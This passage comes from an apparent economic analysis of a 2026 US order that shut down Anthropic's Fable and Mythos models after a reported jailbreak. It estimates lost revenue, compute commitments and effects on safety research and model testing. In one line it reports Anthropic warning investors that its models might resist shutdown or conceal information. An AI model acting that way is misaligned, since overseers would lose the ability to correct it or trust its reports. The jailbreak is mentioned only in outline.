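If officials were right that the jailbreak unlocked everything Mythos could do, other models were not a full substitute. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) criticises the order because it left GPT-5.5 on sale. But the paper also cites British government tests in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while an earlier version of Mythos succeeded more often. Anthropic has published its comparison, although it has a commercial interest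 in making the flaw look small. According to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the government's evidence.

The two sides settled after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique that Amazon reported.

### Why Americans lost access too

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone. Americans could lawfully have kept using them, but Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably tell in real time which ones were foreign.

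This is overcompliance, but its cause differs from that of the French exporters' losses in Russia. Those exporters were partly unsure what the law allowed, whereas Anthropic knew whom it had to exclude but could not identify them. Blocking IP addresses, as OpenAI had done in China, would not have helped, because the order covered a British engineer in Boston as well as one in London, and an IP address does not reveal citizenship.

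Anthropic could have asked users to state their nationality, but some would have lied. Their lies would have put Anthropic at legal risk, because FedEx had been fined despite its ignorance. Checking passports would have been more reliable, but Anthropic had less than five hours between the letter and the shutdown, and it described Fable as a product for hundreds of millions of people.

Business customers make it harder to exclude foreigners, because one company's account may serve thousands of employees and the provider sees only the account. *Total Recall*, an analysis the research firm Forrester published during the shutdown, argues that Anthropic would have had to prove that both it and its customers could exclude foreigners.

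Suppose an American software company has 100 engineers working on the same code, 30 of them foreign nationals. If only the Americans may use Fable, the company needs two sets of tools and has to make sure that no automated program passes a foreign engineer's request to Fable. It may decide that this is too much trouble and stop using Fable. The seller then loses 70 users whom the order did not cover, even if it can tell exactly which of its users are foreign nationals.

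The return of Mythos fits this explanation. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable, so it was more dangerous if misused, yet some customers regained access to it before Fable returned. It had only a few, carefully chosen customers, and the government could approve American organisations by name.

If such orders become common, AI companies would probably lose fewer lawful sales for technical reasons. Suppose Fable would have earned $20 million a day, $12 million of it from Americans, and a system for checking nationality costs $50 million and takes a month to build. The system would not be ready in time to help during a 19-day order. During a year-long order, at a contribution margin of 60%, it would recover its cost after about a week in use. Americans may therefore lose less in a second shutdown than they did in June, although some customers would object to handing over their passports.

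### Foreign employees

The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models. The usual rules on deemed exports exempt permanent residents and refugees, but Anthropic's summary of the order mentions no exceptions. If the order did exempt these groups, Anthropic would have had to know its users' immigration status as well as their citizenship.

The direct cost of a short interruption is small. If 1,000 foreign employees cost their company $1 million each a year and got a tenth less done for 19 days, the loss would be about $5 million. Losing the employees would be much worse. Within hours of the shutdown, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus thought the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to return to China. The restriction lasted less than three weeks, so it is a poor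 test of his prediction. A researcher who expects to lose access to her own work for a year has far more reason to leave.

### How much revenue was at risk

Anthropic's total sales set a rough upper limit on what it lost during the shutdown. *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) reports $4.8 billion for the first quarter. That leaves $11.5 billion for the second quarter, or about $126 million a day. Losing every sale for 19 days would have cost $2.4 billion.

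This limit may be slightly too low, because sales were growing fast and June sales were probably above the monthly average. If June accounted for $4.7 billion of the $11.5 billion, 19 days of sales came to $3.0 billion.

The actual loss must have been well below either figure, because Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best model before Fable. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable and $25 for Opus, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). A customer who moved the same work to Opus still paid Anthropic half as much. The table applies these prices to the $2.4 billion.

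| Share of Anthropic's sales that Fable would have had | Loss if all its work moved to Opus | Loss if half moved | Loss if none moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.12 billion | $0.18 billion | $0.24 billion |
| 30% | $0.36 billion | $0.54 billion | $0.72 billion |
| 50% | $0.60 billion | $0.90 billion | $1.20 billion |

The first row is the most plausible. Fable had been on sale for three days, and Forrester thought most large companies were still testing it and had not built it into their products. Anthropic also lost no revenue from subscribers on a fixed monthly fee unless they cancelled, and some customers may have postponed their work until July. But demand for a new flagship model can grow quickly, so a share of 30% by the end of June is possible.

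The lost profit was even smaller. At a 60% margin, $180 million of lost revenue is $108 million of lost contribution margin. If Anthropic was short of servers that month, it would have recovered part of that by running its other models on the servers it had set aside for Fable.

Anthropic does not seem to have published its own estimate of what the order cost it. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes the order in its share-sale prospectus and warns that similar measures could do "significant reputational harm", but the article gives no estimate of lost sales. Anthropic also warns of "material revenue losses" in the prospectus, but that passage is about its February dispute with the Pentagon.

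FutureSearch, a forecasting company, revised its financial model of Anthropic six days after the order. Its central forecast for annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, because Anthropic's fast-growing programming tool, Claude Code, ran on models that the order did not affect. FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from 88% to 78%, because the company had to disclose the order as a risk in its prospectus, and further questions from the stock-market regulator could delay the sale. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November 2026, so that delay did not happen. These numbers are only one forecaster's judgement, but they agree with the low end of the table.

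### What customers lost

Revenue does not measure the harm to customers. Suppose a company pays $100 to have Fable do a job worth $500 to it. If it has to use Opus instead, it pays $50 for a result worth $400. The company's gain falls from $400 to $350, so it loses $50 in addition to whatever Anthropic loses. If the company is American, both losses count towards the sender cost.

Losing access to Mythos may have delayed its users in finding security flaws. Cody reports that Glasswing had already used Mythos to identify more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. The American partners that got Mythos back first were without it for two weeks, and others waited longer. Vulnerabilities they would have found in that time stayed unfixed, though the partners could have looked for some with other models.

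Some of the harm outlasted the order. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier more often mistakes harmless programming requests for attacks. Fable then passes those requests to Opus 4.8. Within days of Fable's return, users complained that it had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. They also complained about usage limits, but those complaints are a poor measure of the order's effects because Anthropic had charged a premium for heavy use from the start.

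Other AI companies may lose money too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners at first. If a new model would bring in an extra $20 million a day, a two-week wait costs its developer up to $280 million. Such waits could easily cost more than the June shutdown if they were repeated at every launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July, although Fortune (2026) suggested that it might hesitate to release the model for fear of a similar order.

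### Second suppliers

A customer that fears another shutdown can sign up with a second AI provider. Forrester advised companies to list every process that depends on a single model, test a replacement in advance, and write their software so they can switch quickly. It warned against simply moving to a European or Chinese model, since another government could restrict that model too, but suggested exploring foreign providers as a backup.

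Forrester's advice doesn't show what customers did. American companies' growing use of Chinese models on OpenRouter is only weak evidence that they followed the advice, because most of the growth came before June and the models were cheap.

The choice of backup determines who bears the cost. If a customer spends $10 million a year on Claude and moves $2 million of it to OpenAI, Anthropic loses $2 million of revenue but the United States loses almost none. Cody argues that the order gave OpenAI an advantage in this way. If the customer moves the $2 million to a Chinese provider, the United States loses that revenue too. In both cases, an American customer also pays to test and maintain a second system, which is a cost to the country even if there is no further shutdown.

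### Foreign governments

The order affected allies as much as rivals, unlike the controls on chips for China. Washington issued it while running a programme to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the abrupt cut-off showed that the programme's strategy no longer mattered to decision makers.

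In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model, countries that expect a supplier to use its power against them pay for a domestic alternative, even if it is worse. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* similarly predicts that governments will build their own AI models or turn to less restrictive partners. Fortune suggested that foreign customers might move to domestic models, but said Europe had no real competitor to the American ones.

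All of this is prediction, and governments' spending after June will be hard to interpret. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in February 2025, sixteen months before the order, so a European project that opens in 2028 may not be a response to the order. A government that increased its budget soon after June and gave the order as its reason would be better evidence. Even then, the United States would lose sales only if the resulting model was good enough for people to use, and it could take years to find that out.

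### Why later sales cannot settle the question

Anthropic's revenue rose about 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, after growing about 140% in the second. The slowdown could reflect a loss of customer trust after the shutdown, but there are several other possible explanations.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions that users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, that OpenAI's new Astra model was impressive, and that demand may dip in the summer. He also points to Anthropic's handling of customer data. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to detect misuse and admits that this hurts it with customers. However, it introduced the rule before the order. In *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, 赵 adds that the price of Anthropic's tokens had fallen to a record low while competition from open-weight models grew.

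The timing is some evidence against a large effect. 赵 cites an estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by the end of July. That implies sales of $5.2 billion to $5.4 billion in July, the first month after Fable's return, followed by growth of only 3 to 7% a month in August and September. Customers angry about the shutdown could have left at once, which would have made July the weak month. But a large company may need two or three months to test a replacement and move its software, so a delayed effect is possible.

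A loss of this size is also too small to detect reliably in the total. Ten percentage points of growth in the third quarter were worth about $1.2 billion to Anthropic. If an analyst overestimated by two points how much business Astra took from Anthropic, the error would be about $230 million, enough to hide any loss in the first row of the table.

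## What AI companies' accounts imply for compute and safety

A restriction that lasted longer than the June order, or covered more of a company's products, could block far more revenue. Whether an AI company would then buy less computing power or do less safety research depends on how much it earns abroad, how much cash it has and what it has already promised to pay. Anthropic had to publish many of these figures in October 2026 before it could sell shares to the public.

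### Anthropic's revenue, spending and cash

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). The research firm Sacra took its figures for Anthropic's compute costs from an updated filing of 2 November that added third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covers the same update.

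| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.82 | $1.72 |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Investors had given the company money that they could later convert into shares. As the shares rose in value, Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss, although it paid out no cash. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

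By 30 September Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, up from $20.3 billion at the end of 2025. Mowshowitz points out that this is almost as much as it had raised in total by then. In November it raised another $91.6 billion from the public and $26.0 billion from seven companies, including its suppliers Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, according to Anthropic (2026). Together, these sums come to about $250 billion before fees, not counting what it has earned or spent since September.

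About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). The share may have changed since, because Anthropic sold seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. The figure also doesn't separate Europe from Asia, so any estimate of revenue from one region has to assume how the total was split.

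### Why the totals for compute commitments differ

Anthropic rents nearly all of its computing power. Published totals for what it has promised to pay range from $276 billion to $901 billion, and they cover different contracts at different dates.

| Total | Date in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $276 billion | 2 November | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $475 billion | 26 October | Cloud computing from the main providers |
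| $518 billion | September (draft filing) | Ten years of spending with six partners, including $161 billion of equipment leases |
| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | The $475 billion plus leases of chips |
| $895 billion | 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, including recent ones |
| $901 billion | 10 November | The same, updated |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the smallest total. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the $475 billion and $750 billion figures. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the draft. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives another figure, presumably for a different selection of contracts.

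Leases explain most of the gap. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Together with the $475 billion of cloud computing, they total $796 billion, matching Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion. Contracts that Anthropic signed after June probably account for most of the remaining $100 billion.

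The dates of the payments matter more than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the year after 30 September 2026. Anthropic therefore has to pay an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, far more than its current revenue.

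According to its draft filing, Anthropic had $518 billion in spending commitments, and it either could not cancel about 80% of that or had to pay it however little it used. If it spends less with Google than it promised, it owes Google the difference. Its customers have made few such commitments. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract, which would cover a fifth of the next year's payments.

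### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI paid nearly half of the $34 billion to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion that year and operating costs of $12.7 billion, including $7.3 billion for compute.

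Both companies therefore spent more than $2.50 for every dollar they earned, and investors covered over 60% of their costs. Losing foreign customers in 2025 would have hurt them mainly by discouraging those investors. Anthropic's foreign sales that year were only about $1.5 billion, a fifth of its compute bill. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish its foreign revenue. In 2026, Anthropic's revenue has covered almost all its spending, so losing sales would now hurt it much more directly.

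Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes most of its money from advertising. In 2024 it had revenue of $350 billion, about half of it from outside the United States, and an operating profit of $112 billion. It does not report income from its Gemini models separately, so outsiders can't work out what a ban on selling them abroad would cost. Such a ban would leave the advertising business intact, and Google trains its models on its own chips, so its AI research would be much less exposed than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. However, its spending on data centres has risen steeply since 2024.

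### Three cases

The cost to Anthropic of a year-long restriction can be estimated from its third-quarter results. Multiplied by four, these give annual revenue of $68 billion and compute spending of $39 billion. The estimate assumes that sales would otherwise stay level and that no other customers replace those the company loses (a recovery rate of zero).

The contribution margin is harder to estimate. According to Kahn, serving paying customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half, or 15% of revenue, which leaves a margin of 85%. The true margin may be lower, because Anthropic made almost half of its 2025 sales through partners such as Amazon and Google, and the $2.4 billion may not include their fees. The table therefore also shows the 60% margin from the earlier examples.

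| Customers lost for a year | Revenue lost | Margin lost at 85% | As a share of compute spending | As a share of cash | Margin lost at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China-linked only (2% of revenue) | $1.4 billion | $1.2 billion | 3% | 0.5% | $0.8 billion |
| One large region (one-sixth) | $11.3 billion | $9.6 billion | 24% | 4% | $6.8 billion |
| All foreign customers (one-third) | $22.6 billion | $19.2 billion | 49% | 8% | $13.6 billion |

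The 2% for China-linked customers is a guess. Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies, so under a government ban it could lose only customers who have got around that rule or whom the rule doesn't cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives a rough ceiling for those who get around it. Anthropic flagged these customers for breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. If all of them were linked to China and made up 7% of revenue, losing them would cost $4.0 billion a year, or 10% of compute spending. Most were probably breaking other rules, and Anthropic would want to remove them anyway.

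A region that bought half of what Anthropic sells abroad would provide one-sixth of the company's revenue. Europe might buy that much, but the published figures don't confirm it.

Anthropic could survive a year without any foreign customers. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, so the $22.6 billion equals four or five months of growth. If other customers made up half the lost margin, the cost would fall to $9.6 billion.

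A permanent loss of sales is much more dangerous because the compute payments keep rising. If Anthropic spends $117 billion a year on compute and still needs $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of that spending, it has to sell about $200 billion a year. Losing a third of those sales, or $67 billion, would cost it $57 billion of margin every year, enough to use up its present cash in less than five years.

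### From lost revenue to less compute

Anthropic's simplest response to lost sales would be to rent fewer servers. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion, half of its compute bill, on short-term contracts that cost much more than its long-term ones. Losing a large region would reduce its margin by about $2.4 billion a quarter, and Anthropic could save that much by letting some of these contracts expire.

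The expensive short-term contracts also mean that Anthropic would lose less than 85 cents of profit on each dollar of lost foreign sales. If the customers who leave were using capacity that costs twice the average, serving them took 30 cents of each dollar instead of 15, so Anthropic would lose 70 cents of profit. This saving will probably shrink as the capacity under Anthropic's long-term contracts comes into use.

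Losing foreign sales can hurt a company more if investors also lower their expectations. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its November share price, below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). If a threat to its foreign sales had made investors pay 10% less per share, the same shares would have brought in $11.8 billion less, more than a year's lost margin from a large region. The company could have sold more shares to make up for this, but that would have reduced its existing owners' stakes.

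This effect depends on when the restriction comes. Anthropic has just raised money and can wait for a better price. OpenAI has cut the valuation it wants from private investors to $1.25 trillion, and if its costs still exceed its revenue by as much as they did in 2025, it cannot wait as long.

The June order gives some evidence of how investors react. FutureSearch forecast what Anthropic's market value would be 90 days after it went public. Its pessimistic forecast was about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion after the government lifted the controls, while its central forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. FutureSearch therefore judged that a short restriction mostly made bad outcomes worse. Investors then paid well above the central forecast, so the order can't have frightened them much, though they might have paid more without it.

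Lenders matter to Anthropic because other companies borrow to build the computing capacity it rents. Anthropic itself spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. The data centres' owners can raise the money because Anthropic has promised to pay them, and Broadcom has sought $60 billion of debt to fund chips for Anthropic. If lenders doubted that promise and charged one percentage point more on the $60 billion, interest would rise by $600 million a year, and Anthropic would probably pay much of the increase through higher rents on later contracts. A three-week order is unlikely to have this effect. Lenders would worry more about a rule that could return at any time, because some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years.

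Stronger foreign competitors could reduce Anthropic's revenue at home too. New prices and contractual discounts lowered its sales by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A price cut reduces margin more than an equal loss of sales does, because the seller still has to serve the customer. If competition forced Anthropic to cut all its prices by 10% and usage didn't rise, its revenue and margin would each fall by $6.8 billion a year. American customers would save some of that money, which would reduce the cost to the United States.

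At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic buys compute based on a demand scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning that it expects demand to be higher about nine times out of ten. If the company plans as cautiously as it says, it could probably absorb either a foreign ban or a slump in demand, but perhaps not both at once.

### Servers that lost customers leave behind

A restriction can also give researchers more computing power, at least for a time. If the whole $2.4 billion cost of serving customers was for computing, paying customers accounted for 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year. The rest went on training, research and other uses. (Kahn reports $9.7 billion for research computing alone. That is more than Anthropic's total compute spending, so it presumably includes other research costs, such as pay.)

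If a ban removed a third of Anthropic's customers and the company kept all its servers, the share of computing power left for research and other uses would immediately rise from 73% to 82%. Researchers would have about 12% more computing power.

That gain is small next to the loss. At the third-quarter rate of spending, the freed servers cost about $3.5 billion a year, while the lost margin of $19.2 billion would have paid for almost half of Anthropic's compute. Anthropic can keep the extra research capacity only as long as it draws on savings to pay for it. With $250 billion in the bank, it could easily do so for a year, but over several years the lost margin would outweigh the freed servers unless the company found new customers.

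A short ban can reduce an AI company's revenue without reducing its research. A company with plenty of cash but too few servers might even train its next model sooner by using the servers that the ban frees up. Research would gain less if the company sold that capacity to waiting customers instead.

### When contracts shift the cuts elsewhere

A company that has to pay for its servers whatever happens can cut only its other costs. Anthropic's third-quarter costs were about $15.5 billion, excluding a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. It spent $4.9 billion on longer-term compute, $5.0 billion on short-term compute and $5.7 billion on everything else, including staff.

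Losing all foreign customers would cost the company $4.8 billion of margin a quarter. To save that much without drawing on its cash, it would have to cut each spending item by 31%, if it could cut them all equally. If it had to keep paying for longer-term compute, it would have to cut short-term compute and everything else by 45%.

Suppose long-term contracts have replaced all the short-term ones. Anthropic could no longer save money by serving fewer customers, so nothing would offset the lost revenue of $5.7 billion a quarter. This equals all its spending other than compute. No company would dismiss its whole staff to keep its servers, so Anthropic would have to use savings, raise money, renegotiate with suppliers or rent the servers to someone else.

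The suppliers might agree to renegotiate, because a bankrupt customer would pay them even less and several of them own shares in Anthropic. But talks take months, while a manager can freeze hiring in an afternoon. After a sudden loss, a company is therefore likely to cut new projects and staff, which safety research depends on, before it reduces its compute bill.

### What companies disclose about safety

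Safety research includes making AI models behave as their developers intend, understanding how the models work, and finding dangerous abilities before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish many safety results, but they do not appear to publish their annual spending on this research or how much of their computing power it uses.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as safety spending. A classifier that blocks requests for cyberattacks makes a model safer and also makes it possible to sell. A researcher who finds out why a model ignores instructions may improve both its safety and its usefulness. A company could report a large or small safety budget depending on whether it includes all such work.

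OpenAI gave the clearest figure in July 2023, when it promised a new team 20% of the compute it had secured so far, to use over four years. The team was meant to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In May 2024 both of its leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that they had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and press reports at the time said the team had never received its 20%.

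Information on staff is just as patchy. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people at the company working on the risks of very advanced AI had left. The same month, Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% since the start of 2024. Both companies were growing quickly, so neither figure shows how they would treat safety after losing revenue.

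Anthropic discloses more about who makes its decisions than about how much it spends. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' profits against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. These arrangements let directors spend money on safety that would otherwise become profit, but they set no minimum. Mowshowitz thinks the trust is meant to provide good governance rather than safety, and that Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal company to investors.

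### Would safety lose its share?

When an AI company cuts spending, the effect on safety research depends on how managers divide the cut. For example, a hypothetical company that spends $60 billion a year, including $2 billion on safety, might have to save $6 billion after losing a foreign market.

| How the company treats safety | Cut to safety | Cut to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| It gets a fixed share of spending | $0.2 billion (10%) | $5.8 billion (10%) |
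| It loses its money first | $2 billion (100%) | $4 billion (7%) |
| Customers and regulators protect it | None | $6 billion (10%) |

The same loss of revenue can therefore end safety research or leave it untouched, depending on what managers decide. Their decision matters at least as much as the size of the loss.

OpenAI's experience is evidence against the idea that safety gets a fixed share of a company's compute. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, not of any it added later. If its total compute later grew tenfold, OpenAI could have kept that promise while giving safety just 2% of the total. Revenue was rising rapidly when the team complained of shortages, so lack of money can't have been the main reason. More foreign revenue would therefore not necessarily have given the team more compute.

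Some safety work may face deep cuts. Research into problems that more advanced models might cause brings in no sales this year, and a delay to it may go unnoticed for a long time, whereas customers and investors notice immediately when the next model is late. But cutting safety first doesn't save much. In the example, eliminating all safety work covers only a third of the shortfall. The researchers could also leave for a competitor, and the company would then have trouble replacing them once sales recovered.

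Pressure from customers and governments protects safety work that they can check. The June order kept Fable off the market until Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique, so even a manager who cared only about profit would have paid for the classifier. Anthropic also has reason to fear liability. According to Sacra, the company warned investors that its models might resist being shut down or conceal information, and that damages from a catastrophe could exceed its insurance.

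But this protection is narrow. Nobody withheld a licence because Anthropic had too few people studying whether a future model might deceive its developers. If sales fell, spending on classifiers, account checks and security would probably fall less than spending on research without an immediate use.

A company's enforcement of its own rules may be harder to protect because it directly reduces sales. At the third-quarter rate, customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for $3.4 billion to $4.7 billion in annual revenue. A company that has just lost the European market would have more reason to overlook a profitable customer's violations than one that is turning buyers away.

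Anthropic's safety costs may also rise regardless of its revenue. Rijo reports that the company told investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger extra safety rules. The company would then have to fund more safety work from a fixed share of a shrinking budget.

Anthropic could easily afford to protect its safety research for now. Even if it spent $2 billion a year on safety, that would be less than 1% of its $250 billion of cash. If it cut the research after a year without foreign sales, it would be choosing to, since it could still pay for it. An unprofitable company that depended on its next round of investment would have less freedom, particularly if the new investors wanted faster growth.

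A fall in share prices could also reduce funding for safety research outside the companies. Anthropic took a $2 billion charge in a single quarter for matching employees' donations, which suggests how large such gifts can be. Some of the money may go to independent groups that study AI safety, though how much isn't public. If donors give shares and the price falls 20%, the same number of shares pays for 20% less research.

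### Time for testing

Stronger competition can also shorten the time companies spend testing models before release. Suppose, as in the June example, that a new model would bring in $20 million a day at a margin of 85%. Each day of testing then costs $17 million, or about $0.5 billion a month. If a new foreign rival wins over customers who are tired of waiting, the cost might double to $34 million a day. A company willing to give up $0.5 billion would then test for 15 days instead of 30.

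Testing appears to have become shorter under competitive pressure. In April 2025, people who had tested OpenAI's models told the Financial Times that they now had only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. That month OpenAI announced that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Shorter testing is not necessarily worse if more of it is automated, but finding slow or rare failures still takes time.

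Anthropic writes about competition in similar terms. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company will not slow the development of advanced models alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. Zhou reports that it also told investors that strict Western rules could let competitors in less regulated regions move faster. A foreign rival strengthened by an American restriction would add to this competitive pressure.

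Chinese competition would add less pressure to release quickly than the number of new Chinese models might suggest, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already put that pressure on one another. If two American rivals are a month behind Anthropic, a Chinese company six months behind gives it little extra reason to hurry. The pressure would become serious if the Chinese company caught up or offered a model that was nearly as good for a fraction of the price.

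A company may therefore cut testing short however much cash it has. Anthropic could pay for a month of tests with less than 1% of its savings and still release a model early for fear of losing customers. A subsidy for safety research would not remove that incentive, but a rule requiring every developer selling in the same market to test for the same length of time could, if it also covered foreign models.

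## Scenarios that set the cost against the lead it buys

A government may accept lost sales if a larger lead over foreign rivals gives its own AI companies more time to work on safety. In November 2026 the United States tightened its export controls on China again, and two weeks later the research firm Rhodium Group estimated how large the American lead in compute could become.

### The November 2026 rule

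Until that month, Chinese developers that could not buy advanced American chips could lawfully rent them in another country. The Carnegie Endowment reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's B200 does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 36,000 units, so the limit equals about 330 of these chips. INF Tech, the Shanghai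 start-up that allegedly rented 2,300 chips of the same generation in Indonesia, would have far exceeded the limit.

The rule also affects chips that are already abroad. Data centres that served such customers before the rule must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or, according to BIS, "face future export restrictions". But the rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, so ByteDance can keep renting American chips for part of its business.

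Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from these countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Nvidia probably has the most to lose, since it supplies the foreign cloud companies that rent to Chinese developers. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) describes one such arrangement in Malaysia. If the whole $2.5 billion was for Nvidia chips, losing a similar order would cost Nvidia about $1.9 billion in gross profit, at its latest gross margin of 75%. If Nvidia made up 90% of that through sales to other customers, it would lose about $190 million. American companies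 that make servers and networking equipment for these data centres would lose sales too.

American cloud companies could gain or lose. Like Malaysian companies, they need a licence to serve large Chinese customers from data centres outside the United States. But a Malaysian company now also needs a licence for every advanced chip it imports, while an American competitor in Malaysia does not. The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to cover chips that never leave the United States. If Chinese developers can still rent those chips, some of the business will move to American data centres, and the United States will lose less than Nvidia's foreign customers do.

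Nvidia began turning away lawful business before the rule came out. It reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A cloud company that earned 60% of its revenue from Chinese recommendation systems would fail that test, although the rule exempts those systems. After the rule came out, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Nvidia has since announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must use its software to verify where their chips are.

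### Rhodium's estimates of the lead

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
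| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In the scenario with looser controls, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese developers rent American chips through the large US cloud companies. In the scenario with strict enforcement, the administration and Congress restrict remote access to chips, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for selling Nvidia's H200 to China. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

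If total American compute is the same under both policies, strict enforcement leaves China with 40% less compute in 2030 when Chinese production grows quickly, and 71% less when it grows slowly. But this comparison assumes that American policy does not affect Chinese production. Suppose production would have grown slowly under looser controls, but strict enforcement makes it grow quickly. The United States would then have 5 times as much compute as China in 2030 under either policy. It would have given up sales for a lead that was larger in 2027 but no larger by 2030.

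Even in this scenario, the worst for strict enforcement in Rhodium's figures, the 2030 lead is no smaller than with looser controls. The years after 2030 could be worse, because a Chinese chip industry that had grown quickly would keep its factories and customers.

### What the ratios leave out

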